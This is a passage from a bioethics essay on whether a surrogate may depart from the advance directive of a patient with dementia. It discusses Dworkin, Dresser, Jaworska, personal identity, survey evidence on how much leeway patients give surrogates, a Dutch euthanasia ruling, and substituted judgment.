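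The example fits dementia imperfectly, because the deranged man will recover and regain his convictions, and Margo will not. *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* argues that respecting a person's autonomy requires honoring only the desires she still has. On this view, a sleeping patient still has her desires in the relevant sense, but a patient whose dementia has erased the attitudes behind her directive does not. Dworkin's best response is that a directive about dementia would then lose its force in the situation its author wrote it for.

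His argument also requires that the patient actually made a past decision that considered the circumstances she is now in. If a family infers from a man's love of sport that he would not want to live with dementia, they are not exercising his precedent autonomy, because he never made that decision. On this view, substituted judgment is only a way of working out what is good for the patient. The patient must also not have changed her mind while she was still in charge of her life. If Ruth was still in charge of hers when she told her daughter she would try a ventilator, Dworkin's argument favors treating her.

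Dworkin's argument also applies only once a patient has lost the general ability to run her life by her values. He accepts that someone with mild dementia, whose choices are fairly stable and fit the life she has led, keeps her right to choose. A patient could lose the legal capacity to cancel her refusal of a ventilator well before she loses that general ability, so the 2023 act can bind some patients to whom his argument doesn't apply.

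Dworkin called the consequences of his view "austere". He accepted that people may be unable to refuse a patient who pleads for her life, and that they may have good reasons to treat her. He insisted only that they would be violating her autonomy by treating her and should not claim to be respecting it.

### Dresser's case for present interests

In *Life, Death, and Incompetent Patients* (1986), the law professor Rebecca Dresser argued that decisions should serve the interests the patient has now. When healthy people imagine a life worth living, they think of the abilities and activities that make their present lives good, but illness can change what matters to them. A competent patient can revise her decision to reflect that change, but a patient without capacity cannot. She can also no longer value having decided for herself, so following the directive gives her no benefit she can appreciate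 and may harm her.

Dresser recommends a "present best interests" standard, which would have decision-makers look closely at what the patient can still experience, enjoy and suffer. She shows the danger of neglecting this with *In re Spring*, a 1980 Massachusetts case. The patient was a 78-year-old man with dementia who was fully conscious and needed dialysis to live. He sometimes physically resisted it, and staff had to sedate him. Doctors testified that he might live five more years. The court let his family stop the dialysis because his wife and son said he would have wanted that, although it cited no clear evidence of his earlier wishes, and he had accepted dialysis while apparently competent. According to press reports, nurses said he had told them he wanted to live. He had left no directive, so Dworkin could criticize the decision too. But the case shows how a court preoccupied with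 a patient's past can give little attention to his present interests.

Dresser's standard can also count against treatment. *Questions about an Advance Directive* (Hammes, Harter and colleagues, 2014) discusses Mrs. Erickson, a 72-year-old with mid-stage Alzheimer's disease and a failing heart valve. Fifteen years earlier, when she was working full-time, she had asked for every available treatment to preserve her life. Dresser's standard would require her doctors to consider what open-heart surgery and recovery would be like for a woman who might not understand why she was in pain.

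Dresser and Dworkin have little to disagree about when a patient is permanently unconscious, because she has at most a slight interest in treatment, based on the remote chance that she recovers. Their dispute concerns patients who are conscious and get something out of life, and Dresser's case is strongest for patients who get a lot out of it. In her later reply, *Dworkin on Dementia*, Dresser (1995) holds that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive that would hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in her life.

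Dresser has to assume that an interest stops mattering once the person can no longer care about it. That is hard to reconcile with the case of the sailor's boat, or with keeping a promise to someone who has died. But looking after the boat takes nothing from the sailor, while following Margo's directive would deprive her of the rest of a life she enjoys. Dworkin needs to show both that her critical interests survive and that they outweigh everything she has left, and one could accept the first claim but doubt the second.

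### Do people know what they are refusing?

Dresser also objects that people write directives without the information a competent patient would have at the bedside. They do not know what treatments will exist or what the prognosis will be, and they decide without the conversations with doctors and family that help patients work out what they want. Buchanan and Brock (1990), in *Advance directives, personhood, and personal identity*, also deny that an advance choice automatically deserves the same respect as a present one, since treatments and prospects can change after the directive is written.

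Dementia adds a further difficulty because a person may be unable to judge beforehand how she will evaluate her life once she has it. Walsh, in *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives*, draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul's idea of a transformative experience, one that changes how a person evaluates things. For example, someone deciding whether to become a parent cannot evaluate parenthood as she will once she has a child. Similarly, a professor may see no place in a good life for watching the Teletubbies but enjoy it after developing dementia, as *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia* points out in discussing Walsh.

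Persad (2020), in *Advance Directives and Transformative Experience*, replies that there are still good reasons to honor many directives. Competent patients refuse amputations without knowing what life without a leg is like, and doctors respect their refusals. A woman might also predict correctly that she will be happy watching the Teletubbies and refuse treatment anyway, because she does not want her life to end that way. Better information would not change her mind. The objection applies much more strongly to a woman who signed because she expected to be miserable. Ruth's form does not record which reason she had, and a sentence explaining it would help her doctors more than another list of treatments.

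Some evidence suggests that such refusals depend on people's impressions of dementia. *Advance directives for future dementia can be modified by a brief video* describes a German experiment with 278 healthy women, whose average age was 53. The researchers randomly assigned two-thirds of them to imagine having advanced dementia and decide whether they would want life-sustaining treatment in five emergencies. The rest considered the same emergencies without dementia. A short video on dementia care changed what participants wanted. Anyone whose refusal would change after a few minutes of video has probably not thought hard about it, though a video can also persuade people without informing them if it leaves things out. The study included only women and asked them about hypothetical cases.

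Preferences also change over time. Hammes and colleagues' article cites a study in which a third of people changed their preferences about life-sustaining treatment within two years. The broadest evidence comes from *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nguyen and colleagues, 2014), a systematic review of 59 articles. Of the 24 with usable figures, 17 found that more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Preferences were more stable among seriously ill people than among older adults without serious illness, and more stable among people who had done some advance care planning. Refusals of treatment were generally more stable than requests for it.

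These figures favor following a refusal over ignoring it, but a substantial minority of patients have documents that no longer match their views. That is a problem even for Dworkin, who requires that the patient did not change her mind while competent. Eight years is also much longer than two. And the studies followed people who could still state a preference, so they provide little evidence about what happens once dementia removes that ability.

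Studies of people with disabilities offer some evidence on whether people adapt to conditions they once dreaded. Albrecht and Devlieger (1999), in *The Disability Paradox*, interviewed 153 people with disabilities and found that 54% of those with serious and persistent disabilities rated their quality of life as good or excellent. Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) surveyed members of a French association for people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralyzed. Of the 65 with usable answers, 47 said they were happy and 18 unhappy. Only about half of those invited replied, and happier people may have been more willing to do so.

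This supports Dresser's claim that people can find a good life in circumstances they would have feared. But 58% of the respondents in the French survey said they would not want resuscitation if their hearts stopped. The unhappy minority was too small to account for that figure, so many people who called themselves happy must have felt the same way. A patient's contentment is therefore weak evidence that she would want doctors to save her life. These respondents could also think over their situation and state a view, whereas Margo may be happy partly because she can no longer compare her life with the one she had.

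### Jaworska and the patient who still has values

Dworkin's argument depends on the claim that a patient with serious dementia has lost the capacity for autonomy. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska challenged that claim by dividing the capacity into the ability to value things and the ability to act on one's values in a complicated world. Alzheimer's disease can destroy the second long before the first. A woman in the middle stages may care deeply about her family and believe in helping others, but forget from one minute to the next what she was doing to act on those values.

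Jaworska thinks the ability to value gives a person authority over her own care. If a patient still has this ability but needs help acting on her values, a surrogate can provide it. Suppose she once valued her independence most and signed a refusal for that reason, but now cares most about being with her children. Her surrogate should act on what she cares about now. On this account she can still have critical interests, including new ones, so the conflict is between her past and present convictions rather than between a past conviction and a present pleasure.

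This works only if someone can tell a value from a liking. Jaworska argues, roughly, that a person who values something thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, whereas she could lose her taste for a food without minding. Hammes and colleagues advise doctors to talk with Mrs. Erickson about what she enjoys, fears and hopes for, because a patient who can't reason about a treatment may still communicate these things. They imagine her answering that her greatest pleasures are daily walks and fried food, or that all she wants is a long life wherever she lives. Only the second answer looks much like a value, and even that could be a passing remark. A clinician would want to see her express the same concern on different days and show it in what she does.

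Jaworska's reply is strongest for moderate dementia, where Dworkin's argument seems harshest, but it protects fewer patients as the disease progresses. Seana Shiffrin, another critic of Dworkin, sets a lower threshold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, she holds that controlling one's experience through one's own choices is part of what makes autonomy worth protecting, so a patient who can still choose and show a will has a claim to be heeded. Her view covers patients in later stages of dementia, but a defender of Dworkin can say that choosing a song is too different from deciding how one's life should end to override that earlier decision.

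Jaworska, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, makes a further argument about patients who have lost even the capacity to value. She argues that dementia at the end of an otherwise successful life can do only limited damage to that life's story, while the patient's survival is now at stake. A present interest in continuing to live can therefore outweigh even a serious interest in how one's life story ends. Dworkin's defenders could reasonably object that this argument limits how much the ending can matter, and that the woman who signed the directive may have thought it mattered more.

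In variant A, Ruth recognizes her daughter, and her doctors could look for signs that the relationship still matters to her as more than a source of comfort. In variant B, she recognizes nobody. She might still value being kind to the people around her, but her doctors would have less evidence to judge by. Her directive depends on what she can recognize and do, which may not match what she can value.

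### Is she the same person?

A more radical objection is that the woman who signed the directive no longer exists and the patient is literally another person. This is a stronger claim than the everyday remark that someone with dementia is "a different person", which means only that her qualities have changed. *It changes your mind* illustrates the distinction with a caterpillar that becomes a butterfly, which looks entirely different but is still the same insect.

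The objection usually relies on the British philosopher Derek Parfit's view that identity over time depends on connections between memories, intentions, beliefs and desires, and comes in degrees. Dresser uses this view to argue that if almost no connections remain, the earlier person has no more right than a stranger to decide the present person's fate. She does not need it for her main argument, because interests can change a great deal within one life. Gligorov and Vitrano (2011) suggest that earlier wishes may become "obsolete" when illness has greatly altered someone's psychology and her autonomy cannot return.

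The philosopher Allen Buchanan accepts that identity could be lost but denies that this frees the patient from her directive. In *Advance directives and the personal identity problem*, Buchanan (1988) argues that damage severe enough to end the original person also destroys some of what makes anyone a person, so there is no second person whose rights the directive could violate. In their later book, Buchanan and Brock added that the earlier self has something like a property right over this successor, much as people have a say in what happens to their corpses.

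This argument works only if a patient never loses her identity before she loses personhood. Buchanan and Brock agree that if a patient became a new person while still having a person's capacities, the earlier person could not govern her care. The comparison with a corpse is also strained, because a patient who has lost the capacities of a person may still feel pain and enjoy music, and a property right seems a poor reason to deny her treatment.

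Jeff McMahan reaches a similar conclusion without claiming that anyone has ceased to exist. In his view, a person has less reason to care about her own future as her psychological ties to it weaken, so Margo's earlier and present selves have only weak reasons to care about each other. He still gives priority to the earlier self when the patient is no longer a person, partly because he doubts that someone with severe dementia has a strong interest in continuing to live. Anyone who has met a patient like Margo may find that doubt the least convincing part of his argument.

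Hardly anyone treats dementia as the death of one person and the arrival of another. *Advance directives as a tool to respect patients' values and preferences* observes that people who fear a diagnosis fear what will happen to *them*. The identity argument would also invalidate more than the treatment instruction. If the person who signed Ruth's directive no longer exists, then someone else appointed her daughter as agent, and Ruth's earlier values are no guide to what this new person would choose. A surrogate therefore cannot use the argument to set aside the refusal and still keep the authority granted by the same document.

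Dworkin conceded that he would have to abandon many of his conclusions if identity does not survive dementia. But this objection undermines his argument only in the most advanced cases, where little connects the patient to her past, and those patients also tend to have the fewest present interests that could weigh against following the directive.

### What people think when asked

Some researchers have tested these ideas on the public. Brian Earp, Stephen Latham and Kevin Tobia argued in 2020 that such experiments are especially relevant to medicine because ordinary people must make these decisions and live with them. Popular opinion can show whether a philosopher's starting assumption is as widely shared as the argument needs, though it can't show which argument is right.

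The legal scholar James Toomey reported for the Petrie-Flom Center (2022) that when participants in his small study judged whether a person was entitled to decide, they mainly considered whether she was still herself, rather than how well her mind worked. Earp, Ivar Hannikainen, Samuel Dale and Latham ran a larger experiment in which a patient's directive conflicted with her current preferences. Participants who judged that she was still her "true self" tended to follow her current preferences over the directive.

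These participants seem to have treated being oneself as a qualification for making new decisions. The identity objection suggests the reverse, that a directive binds a patient who is still the same person and lapses if she has become someone else. The participants' view is closer to Jaworska's, though a "true self" is vaguer than a capacity to value.

Toomey and colleagues then asked whether people judge these conflicts differently when they imagine themselves as the patient. *Capacity and Medical Decision-Making in First- and Third-Person Perspectives* (Toomey, 2024) reports their survey of 1,445 Americans. Each participant read about someone who had expressed one treatment preference with capacity and the opposite preference after serious cognitive decline. Participants were more likely to follow the later preference when the patient was a friend or a stranger, and more likely to insist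 on the earlier one when they imagined themselves as the patient. They were also more likely to believe that another person with dementia was still her true self than that they themselves would be.

So a daughter may sincerely honor her mother's present wishes even though the mother would have rejected that choice for herself and the daughter would reject it for her own future. The result does not show which perspective is mistaken. People imagining their own dementia may fear it too much, while people imagining someone else's may more easily see a person who still wants things. The Psychologist notes that the sample did not represent the US population, and nobody in it was making a real decision.

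### The Dutch euthanasia case

In an especially difficult Dutch case, a patient's directive conflicted with her later behavior. Dutch law lets a doctor end a patient's life at her request if she is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement, and it accepts a written request made before she lost capacity. The patient, who had Alzheimer's disease, had written that she wanted euthanasia rather than life in a nursing home for people with dementia. In a later version of the directive, she wrote that she wanted euthanasia when she herself thought the time was right.

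By 2016 she was 74 and living in a nursing home, where she was often distressed. She frequently said she wanted to die, but at other times said it was not yet time. Her doctor judged that she could no longer understand the decision and did not ask her to confirm it. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her. When the woman moved to get up during the injections despite the sedative, her family held her while the doctor finished.

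Prosecutors brought charges, and a court in The Hague cleared the doctor in 2019. In April 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld that outcome. It ruled that a doctor may act on a written request from a patient with advanced dementia who can no longer express her will, if the other legal conditions are met. The doctor may consider what the patient evidently meant, not only the literal words of the request. But the patient's behavior and remarks still matter, because they may show that her condition is not the one she had in mind when she wrote it.

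The court thus treated what the patient does now as evidence about whether her request applies, but did not give her the power to cancel it. *New VSED Advance Directive* defends a similar distinction for people who have asked their caregivers to stop giving them food and drink once they reach advanced dementia. A patient who reaches for food wants something to eat. She has not revoked her directive, because that would require her to understand what she was revoking, and she has not formed a new opinion about living with dementia.

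That seems right about revocation, but it does not mean the desire can be ignored. A person can have a strong interest in eating, or in not being held down, without having any opinion about her directive. Secret sedation makes the problem worse because it suppresses behavior that might have shown her doctor what she wanted or feared.

The wording of the request is the other weak point. If a patient writes that she wants to die when *she* thinks the time is right, a literal reading requires her to make one more decision, which she may no longer be able to make. The doctor and the courts had to decide whether she meant that as a condition or had assumed she would be able to say when. Under Dworkin's theory, others should respect the decision she made, but that does not help here because they were unsure what it was.

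The case also differs from Margo's, so the ruling gives limited support to the idea that a directive should prevail over a happy patient's interest in living. This woman was suffering, so her past wishes and present interests may have agreed. A contented patient would not have met the Dutch requirement of unbearable suffering. A Dutch doctor may also decline a written request for euthanasia, whereas doctors must usually follow a valid refusal of a ventilator.

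### Speaking for the patient as she is now

If Dworkin is right, once a clear refusal applies, a surrogate's main task is to report what the patient decided and make sure others respect it. If Dresser or Jaworska is right about even some patients, someone also has to find out what the patient's life is like now and argue for her interests in it. This differs from substituted judgment because a competent Ruth might be horrified if she were shown her present life, so someone speaking for Ruth as she is now may have to argue against what the competent Ruth would have wanted.

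The two jobs require different evidence. To report what Ruth would have chosen, her daughter needs to remember old conversations and know what her mother believed. To speak for Ruth's present interests, someone needs to know what she enjoys, what frightens her, whether she still cares about anyone or anything, and how she reacts when staff touch her face or restrain her hands. A nursing-home aide who sees her every day may know more about these things than a daughter who visits once a month.

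Present interests will not always favor treatment. For Ruth, two weeks on a ventilator could mean sedation, a tube she keeps trying to pull out, and strangers doing painful things that nobody can explain to her. Her contentment in her nursing home is a reason to try to get her back there, but whoever speaks for her has to consider what the attempt would put her through and how likely it is to succeed.

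Ruth's daughter may do both jobs, and it would help if she kept them apart. "She told me she would want to try it" reports a past wish, which other evidence might confirm or contradict. "She is happy, and she should have the chance to go on being happy" is a claim about Ruth now, which could be true even if Ruth would once have refused the ventilator. If the daughter presents the second claim as a report of Ruth's past wishes, the doctors may believe they are following those wishes when they are setting them aside for her present good.

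## What could entitle a surrogate to depart from the directive?

Someone can agree with Dworkin that a competent choice keeps its authority and still think a surrogate may sometimes depart from a directive. The patient may have wanted her surrogate to have the last word. Someone has to apply the directive to events the patient did not foresee. The surrogate may know of wishes the patient never wrote down. Some philosophers also think relatives have a claim of their own, because they have to live with the consequences. These grounds permit different departures, and a surrogate may have one without the others.

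### Delegation

A patient can put someone in charge without giving that person leeway. *Using a self-directed workbook to support advance care planning* quotes two care-home residents, both 88. "Ellen" wanted her family and friends to "balance my wishes with their own". "Tim" had put his sons in charge, but said they knew his "rules and wishes" and he would not deviate from them. Ellen's family may be doing what she asked if they depart from something she wrote, while Tim's sons would be disobeying him.

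Some directives explicitly give the surrogate leeway. *Flaws in advance directives that request withdrawing assisted feeding in late-stage dementia* gives the example of the Dartmouth Dementia Directive, whose stated purpose is "to provide guidance and not to limit the authority of" the patient's agent. A doctor who held the agent to every word of that document would go against the patient's wishes.

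Most directives are less explicit, and appointing an agent is weak evidence that the patient delegated the authority to depart from the instructions. An agent who must follow every instruction still has to talk to the doctors, make the decisions the instructions leave open, and press the hospital to comply. A patient who took the trouble to write a refusal presumably wanted it to count. The best reply is that many patients say they would give a surrogate some freedom when researchers ask how strictly they want their instructions followed.

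A surrogate who relies on delegation also has to accept precedent autonomy. The patient chose in the past to give her leeway, so she can't cite it as her authority and also argue that the patient's past choices no longer matter.

### How much leeway patients give

Sehgal and colleagues (1992), in *How Strictly Do Dialysis Patients Want Their Advance Directive Followed?*, asked 150 patients with capacity whether they would want dialysis continued or stopped if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease. They then asked how much leeway each patient's doctor and surrogate should have to override that choice if overriding it were in the patient's best interests. Of the patients, 39% gave no leeway, 19% a little, 11% a lot, and 31% complete leeway.

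These results show 61% of patients giving at least a little leeway, or equally, 58% giving little or none. Seven in ten chose one of the extremes, so an average would describe few of them. The researchers also told patients to assume that overriding the directive would be good for them, which nobody can guarantee in practice. Some patients might have given less leeway to a surrogate who merely *believed* she was acting in their interests. The 39% who gave none did so even when told to assume that they would benefit.

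The figures were higher in two American hospital projects, HELP, which studied older inpatients, and SUPPORT, which studied seriously ill ones. In an analysis published in 2000, 70.8% of 513 HELP patients and 78.0% of 646 SUPPORT patients preferred to have their family and physician decide about resuscitation if they lost capacity, rather than have their own stated preference followed.

These figures do not show that three-quarters of patients would let a daughter overrule a directive. The alternative to the patient's own preference was the family *and* the physician, and the result doesn't show who should prevail if those two disagree. Neither option fit well for a patient who wanted her family to follow her wishes unless they had a strong reason not to. Some patients may also have handed over the decision because they expected their families to choose as they would have.

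Sulmasy, Hughes and colleagues (2007), in *How would terminally ill patients have others make decisions for them*, asked how much control patients wanted over such decisions. They interviewed 147 patients with cancer, heart failure or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, and interviewed them again three and six months later. Most patients wanted a shared decision, with slightly more weight on their own wishes than on those of their loved ones. Older patients wanted to rely more on others, while women and people with a college education wanted more independence.

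The average preference about loved ones barely changed over the six months, but only 57% of patients wanted the same degree of control at three months as at the start. So permission to depart from an instruction can go out of date, just as the instruction can. If a surrogate objects that her mother signed a refusal long ago, the same objection applies to any leeway her mother granted that day.

### Whether people have thought it through

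People might give leeway in a survey only because they haven't considered what a surrogate could do with it. *How Important Is 'Accuracy' of Surrogate Decision-Making for Research Participation?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2013) tested this in the related setting of medical research. The researchers recruited 503 people aged 50 or over who lived near Ann Arbor, Michigan, and described four possible studies of Alzheimer's disease, ranging from a drug trial to experimental gene transfer by brain surgery. Participants said whether they would want to take part if they had lost capacity. They then said how much "freedom or leeway" they would give a close family member "to go against your preference".

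At first, between 57% and 71% gave some or complete leeway, depending on the study. The researchers then randomly assigned 212 participants to a day of expert talks and small-group discussion, which 160 of them attended. Another 141 received written material, and 150 only filled in the surveys. The talks gave participants good reasons to be wary by covering abuses that included the Nazi experiments and the Tuskegee study. Even so, the discussion group became somewhat more willing to give leeway than the survey-only group in three of the four studies. Only the increase for a lumbar puncture study appeared both on the day and a month later. A month after the session, 71% of the discussion group would give leeway for the gene transfer study.

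This makes it hard to dismiss leeway as a thoughtless answer. But most people who granted leeway chose "some" over "complete", and the researchers defined neither term. Only 29% of the eligible people they contacted agreed to join, and those willing to spend a day discussing dementia research may be more trusting than most.

In their comments, participants who gave leeway mainly said that the family member would have newer or better information. Those who refused it mostly thought that going against their wishes was wrong in principle, and one wrote that "the choices I make about my fate are mine". A surrogate who has learned of a new treatment, or of a better prognosis than the patient expected, therefore has the kind of reason that many people would accept for departing from their directive, though those who refuse leeway on principle would not.

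Patients may also give relatives more leeway to decline something than to impose it. Of the participants who wanted to join a study, 74% to 81% would let a relative keep them out, but only 36% to 43% of those who did not want to join would let a relative enroll them. Ruth's daughter wants to impose something that Ruth refused, so the lower figures seem closer to her case. The hospital projects found the opposite pattern, with patients who did not want resuscitation more likely to leave the decision to family and physician. Perhaps they expected their families to agree with them, or perhaps being overruled seems less alarming when it might save one's life than when it mainly serves research. Either way, a general willingness to give leeway does not settle whether a surrogate may start a treatment that the patient refused.

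### Evidence from other countries

In some cultures, patients may expect their families to decide as a matter of course, but the evidence for this is thin. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* (Khaleghparast, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 studies, including two from South Korea and one from Japan. It pooled the four with usable figures on surrogates and estimated that 54% of patients preferred a surrogate to decide, with a confidence interval of 17% to 90%. The estimate rose to 71% when one study, which had reported 2%, was excluded.

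The researchers also describe recording the share of patients who had *designated* a surrogate. This doesn't show how much freedom those patients wanted the surrogate to have, since a man can name his wife and still expect her to follow his instructions, as Tim expected of his sons. In one of the Korean studies, which had 48 participants, patients often preferred a spouse as surrogate, but that doesn't show how freely they wanted the spouse to decide either.

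Japanese surrogates' accounts suggest that they do consider the patient. *Grounds for surrogate decision-making in Japanese clinical practice* sorted their stated reasons into four broad groups, including one centered on the patient's preferences and another on the patient's interests. One surrogate said that because the patient's preferences were clear, "my decisions never wavered". A hospital that assumed a Japanese patient had given her family leeway to depart from her directive would be guessing from her nationality.

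### Why a fixed rule misreads many patients

If a patient gave her surrogate leeway to depart from the directive, a doctor who defers to the surrogate is following the patient's own preference about how others should decide. If she refused leeway, the surrogate needs a justification other than delegation.

A hospital that applied one rule to everyone would therefore go against many patients' wishes about how decisions should be made. On Sehgal's figures, always following the directive would go against the wishes of the 42% who gave a lot of leeway or complete leeway, while always deferring to the surrogate would go against those of the 39% who gave none and probably many of the 19% who gave only a little. On the hospital projects' figures, always following the directive would go against the wishes of more than 70% of patients, and always deferring to the surrogate would go against those of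 22% to 29%. The two rules would lead to different treatment less often than these percentages suggest, because surrogates usually agree with the directive.

The surveys also give reason to doubt that everyone who leaves the 2023 act's flexibility box blank means to refuse leeway. The law needs some default for a blank box, and the strict one at least lets people rely on a refusal without having to add that they mean it. But if Ruth never noticed the box, the blank shows little about what she wanted. Her daughter could fairly say that many people in Ruth's position would have marked it, though what other people would have done does not amount to permission from Ruth.

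It would be better to ask patients how much leeway they would give a surrogate. Kim and colleagues recommend that anyone who asks people about their future preferences ask this too. A patient may allow departures in only one direction, so it would help to ask separately whether the surrogate may stop a treatment the patient requested and whether she may start one the patient refused.

### Does leeway extend to a default surrogate?

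Ruth chose her daughter as her surrogate. If she hadn't appointed anyone, the law might have given the decision to the same daughter, and one might think any leeway Ruth would have allowed her should still apply.

The surveys give this some support, because researchers generally asked about family or loved ones, not only appointed agents. *Dialysis patients' preferences for family-based advance care planning* (1999) found that patients were most comfortable with legislation that gave families authority over end-of-life decisions if the patient lost capacity. About half had discussed such decisions with relatives, but only 6% with physicians.

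But a patient who wants her family to decide matters her directive doesn't cover may not want them to contradict what it says. And when an interviewer mentions "a close family member", a respondent probably pictures someone she trusts. The person with first legal claim to decide for her may be a husband she has drifted apart from, or one of three children who cannot agree.

So leeway a patient gave a named agent should normally stay with that agent and any alternate she also chose. The Commission's flexibility box fits this reading, since it refers to what "my Agent knows about me". If Ruth had marked the box and her daughter had then died, a nephew who was next in line would not have the same leeway. He would need evidence that Ruth had trusted him, or had wanted whoever was deciding to use their own judgment. It would count if she had often told the whole family "you'll have to decide when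 the time comes". Default surrogates are less likely to have such evidence, but some may.

### Interpretation

A surrogate who interprets a directive is not, strictly speaking, departing from it. She claims that it means something other than what the doctors think, or that it does not cover the case. The national ethics committee of the US veterans' health system reminds clinicians that patients' preferences are open to interpretation and that the surrogate is usually best able to interpret them (*Ethical Aspects of the Relationship Between Clinicians and Surrogate Decision Makers*, 2007).

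Allowing unstated exceptions is risky because a surrogate who dislikes an instruction can nearly always find one. But *Flaws in advance directives that request withdrawing assisted feeding in late-stage dementia* considers a directive that refuses life-sustaining treatment once the patient cannot recognize her own children. Suppose she reaches that point but is serene and smiles at people. The article warns that applying the condition without considering exceptions could end her life too early.

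Whether Ruth's serenity is an exception to her refusal depends on why she drew the line where she did. If she had written that she dreaded being frightened among strangers, her calm would remove the reason for her refusal, and a surrogate could fairly conclude that it doesn't apply. But if she had written that she did not want her children to watch her forget them, her calm would make no difference. Ruth gave no reason on her form. In variant B, where all three losses have occurred, her daughter would have to add the words "unless I seem content," which looks more like amending the document than interpreting it.

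A defender of surrogates can answer that some readings are plainly better than others, and that doctors can usually tell. One test is whether the surrogate's reading would still be reasonable if she wanted the opposite outcome. In variant A, where Ruth still recognizes her daughter, the daughter reads "and" as requiring all three losses. Even someone who wanted to withhold the ventilator would have to admit that "and" normally means this. The exception for contentment is much less likely to occur to someone who doesn't already want to treat Ruth.

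A surrogate may be better able than a doctor or judge to interpret a directive because she knows the patient. A daughter may know what her mother meant by "caring for myself", or which relative's death her mother had in mind when she signed. A default surrogate who barely knew the patient lacks this advantage, so her interpretation deserves less deference morally, even where the law requires clinicians to accept it if it is reasonable.

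### Knowledge of the patient

A surrogate may know of something the patient said after signing the directive, or she may think she understands what the patient cared about better than a form could express. Claiming to report a wish is different from claiming to have worked out what would suit the patient. *Reconceptualizing the Experience of Surrogate Decision Making* (2009) makes a similar distinction between reports and genuine decisions, though it concerns patients who left no directive.

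If a patient expressed a different wish after signing the directive, while still competent, that is a strong reason to depart from it, even on Dworkin's view. But doctors may doubt a report of such a wish when the only witness is the surrogate who wants the treatment. Surrogates can fairly reply that most people discuss dying in private conversation, so a rule that ignored uncorroborated reports would also ignore many real changes of mind. The doctors should therefore test the report without assuming that it is false. It is more credible if the daughter can recall what prompted the conversation and what her mother said, and if her account has stayed the same.

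A claim to deeper knowledge is harder to test. In *The Different Moral Bases of Patient and Surrogate Decision‐Making*, Brudney (2018) argues that patients and surrogates share one justification for deciding. *The Intimate Responsibility of Surrogate Decision‐Making* (2018) summarizes it as the presumption that the patient knows her own interests best and the surrogate knows the patient best. But the moral arguments for letting each of them decide differ. A surrogate's authority therefore seems more fragile. A competent patient may make a choice that puzzles everyone who knows her, because it is her life, but a surrogate who cannot connect her decision to anything she knows about the patient has lost her main claim to be making it. Surrogates' knowledge is also limited, since they often fail to predict what patients would choose.

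Substituted judgment is difficult partly because surrogates must predict what the patient would have chosen. Sim and Wrigley (2026), in *Proxy consent to clinical research participation*, explain that this means describing her choice in the possible world most like ours in which she can choose. But several such worlds may be equally close to ours. In one, Ruth becomes lucid for an hour and remembers how pleasant her days have been. In another, she becomes lucid and sees herself as she would have at 73. She might accept the ventilator in the first world and refuse it in the second, and nothing in her history shows which world the surrogate should consult. Sim and Wrigley think the problem is worse for research than for treatment, because people are more likely to have talked about treatment, but it arises for treatment too.

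### Authenticity instead of prediction

Brudney, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, thinks predicting the patient's choice is the wrong aim anyway. He distinguishes agency, the capacity to make choices, from authenticity, the capacity to be "a distinctive individual" (quoted in Sim and Wrigley). When a competent patient decides, we respect her agency. Once she can no longer decide, he argues, she has no agency left to respect or violate. A guess about what she would have chosen is not a choice she made. A surrogate can still find out what treatment would fit the person she has been, with her beliefs and values over time.

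Brudney's latest article develops this with four measures of how much weight the answer deserves. *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* (Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson, 2025) lists them: how consistent the patient's values are over time, how consistent they are with one another at any one time, how far she has reflected on and endorsed them, and how committed she is to them. Brudney compares two Jehovah's Witnesses who would both refuse a blood transfusion. One has been devout for many years. The other converted recently, is not very observant, and has belonged to several other faiths. Standard substituted judgment gives the same answer for both. Brudney thinks that answer should nearly settle the matter for the first man but may count for little with the second.

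Under this approach, Ruth's doctors would ask how her refusal fits the rest of her life. She may have guarded her independence, nursed her own mother through dementia, and told everyone for thirty years that she would not go the same way. Or she may have ticked the refusal in a lawyer's office while arranging her will and never mentioned it again. In the second case, her daughter could argue more plausibly that the ventilator fits the person Ruth was.

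But competent people do not have to be consistent or reflective to refuse treatment. If the recent convert were awake and refused blood, doctors would respect his refusal, even if he had changed churches many times. It is not obvious why his refusal should lose force because he wrote it down in advance. Brudney can answthat he no longer has the capacity that doctors would be respecting in that conversation. But that brings back the dispute over precedent autonomy, and anyone who sides with Dworkin will say that the man exercised his agency over exactly this situation when he signed the form. Brudney's argument therefore gives a surrogate good reason to distrust a confident guess about what the patient would have wanted, but a much weaker reason to set aside what she wrote.

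Moore and colleagues report that even commentators who share Brudney's doubts are reluctant to abandon substituted judgment. They find that only one, the physician John Lantos, fully accepts that uncertainty at the bedside will remain however well people communicate their values. They also suggest that struggling together to work out what the patient would say may have moral worth even if nobody can answer accurately. That could be true for a family without a written directive, but it is less helpful when the patient has already given an answer in one.

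In a related proposal, the "endorsed life" approach, John Phillips and David Wendler look to the life the patient valued, whether or not she lived it. If a man worked every weekend but always wished he had spent more time with his children, Brudney would look to the life he led, while Phillips and Wendler would look to the one he wished for. A surrogate who knew him only as a colleague might know how he lived without knowing that he wished for something else.

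### Substituted interests

In 2010, the physician Daniel Sulmasy and the ethicist Lois Snyder proposed a method called substituted interests. It still holds that the patient's own values should govern, but it does not ask the surrogate to predict what she would choose. The clinician describes the patient's condition, prognosis and options, and the surrogate describes her relationships, values and known wishes. Together they work out which option would be best for this particular patient. Sim and Wrigley explain that the surrogate supplies the patient's values, in addition to her preferences or in place of them.

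This is easier to do honestly than substituted judgment. Ruth's daughter might have no idea whether her mother would accept two weeks on a ventilator, but she can say that Ruth hated hospitals, loved company, and put up with a lot of pain to attend a grandson's wedding. The doctor can then explain what the two weeks would involve and how likely Ruth is to return to the nursing home she enjoys.

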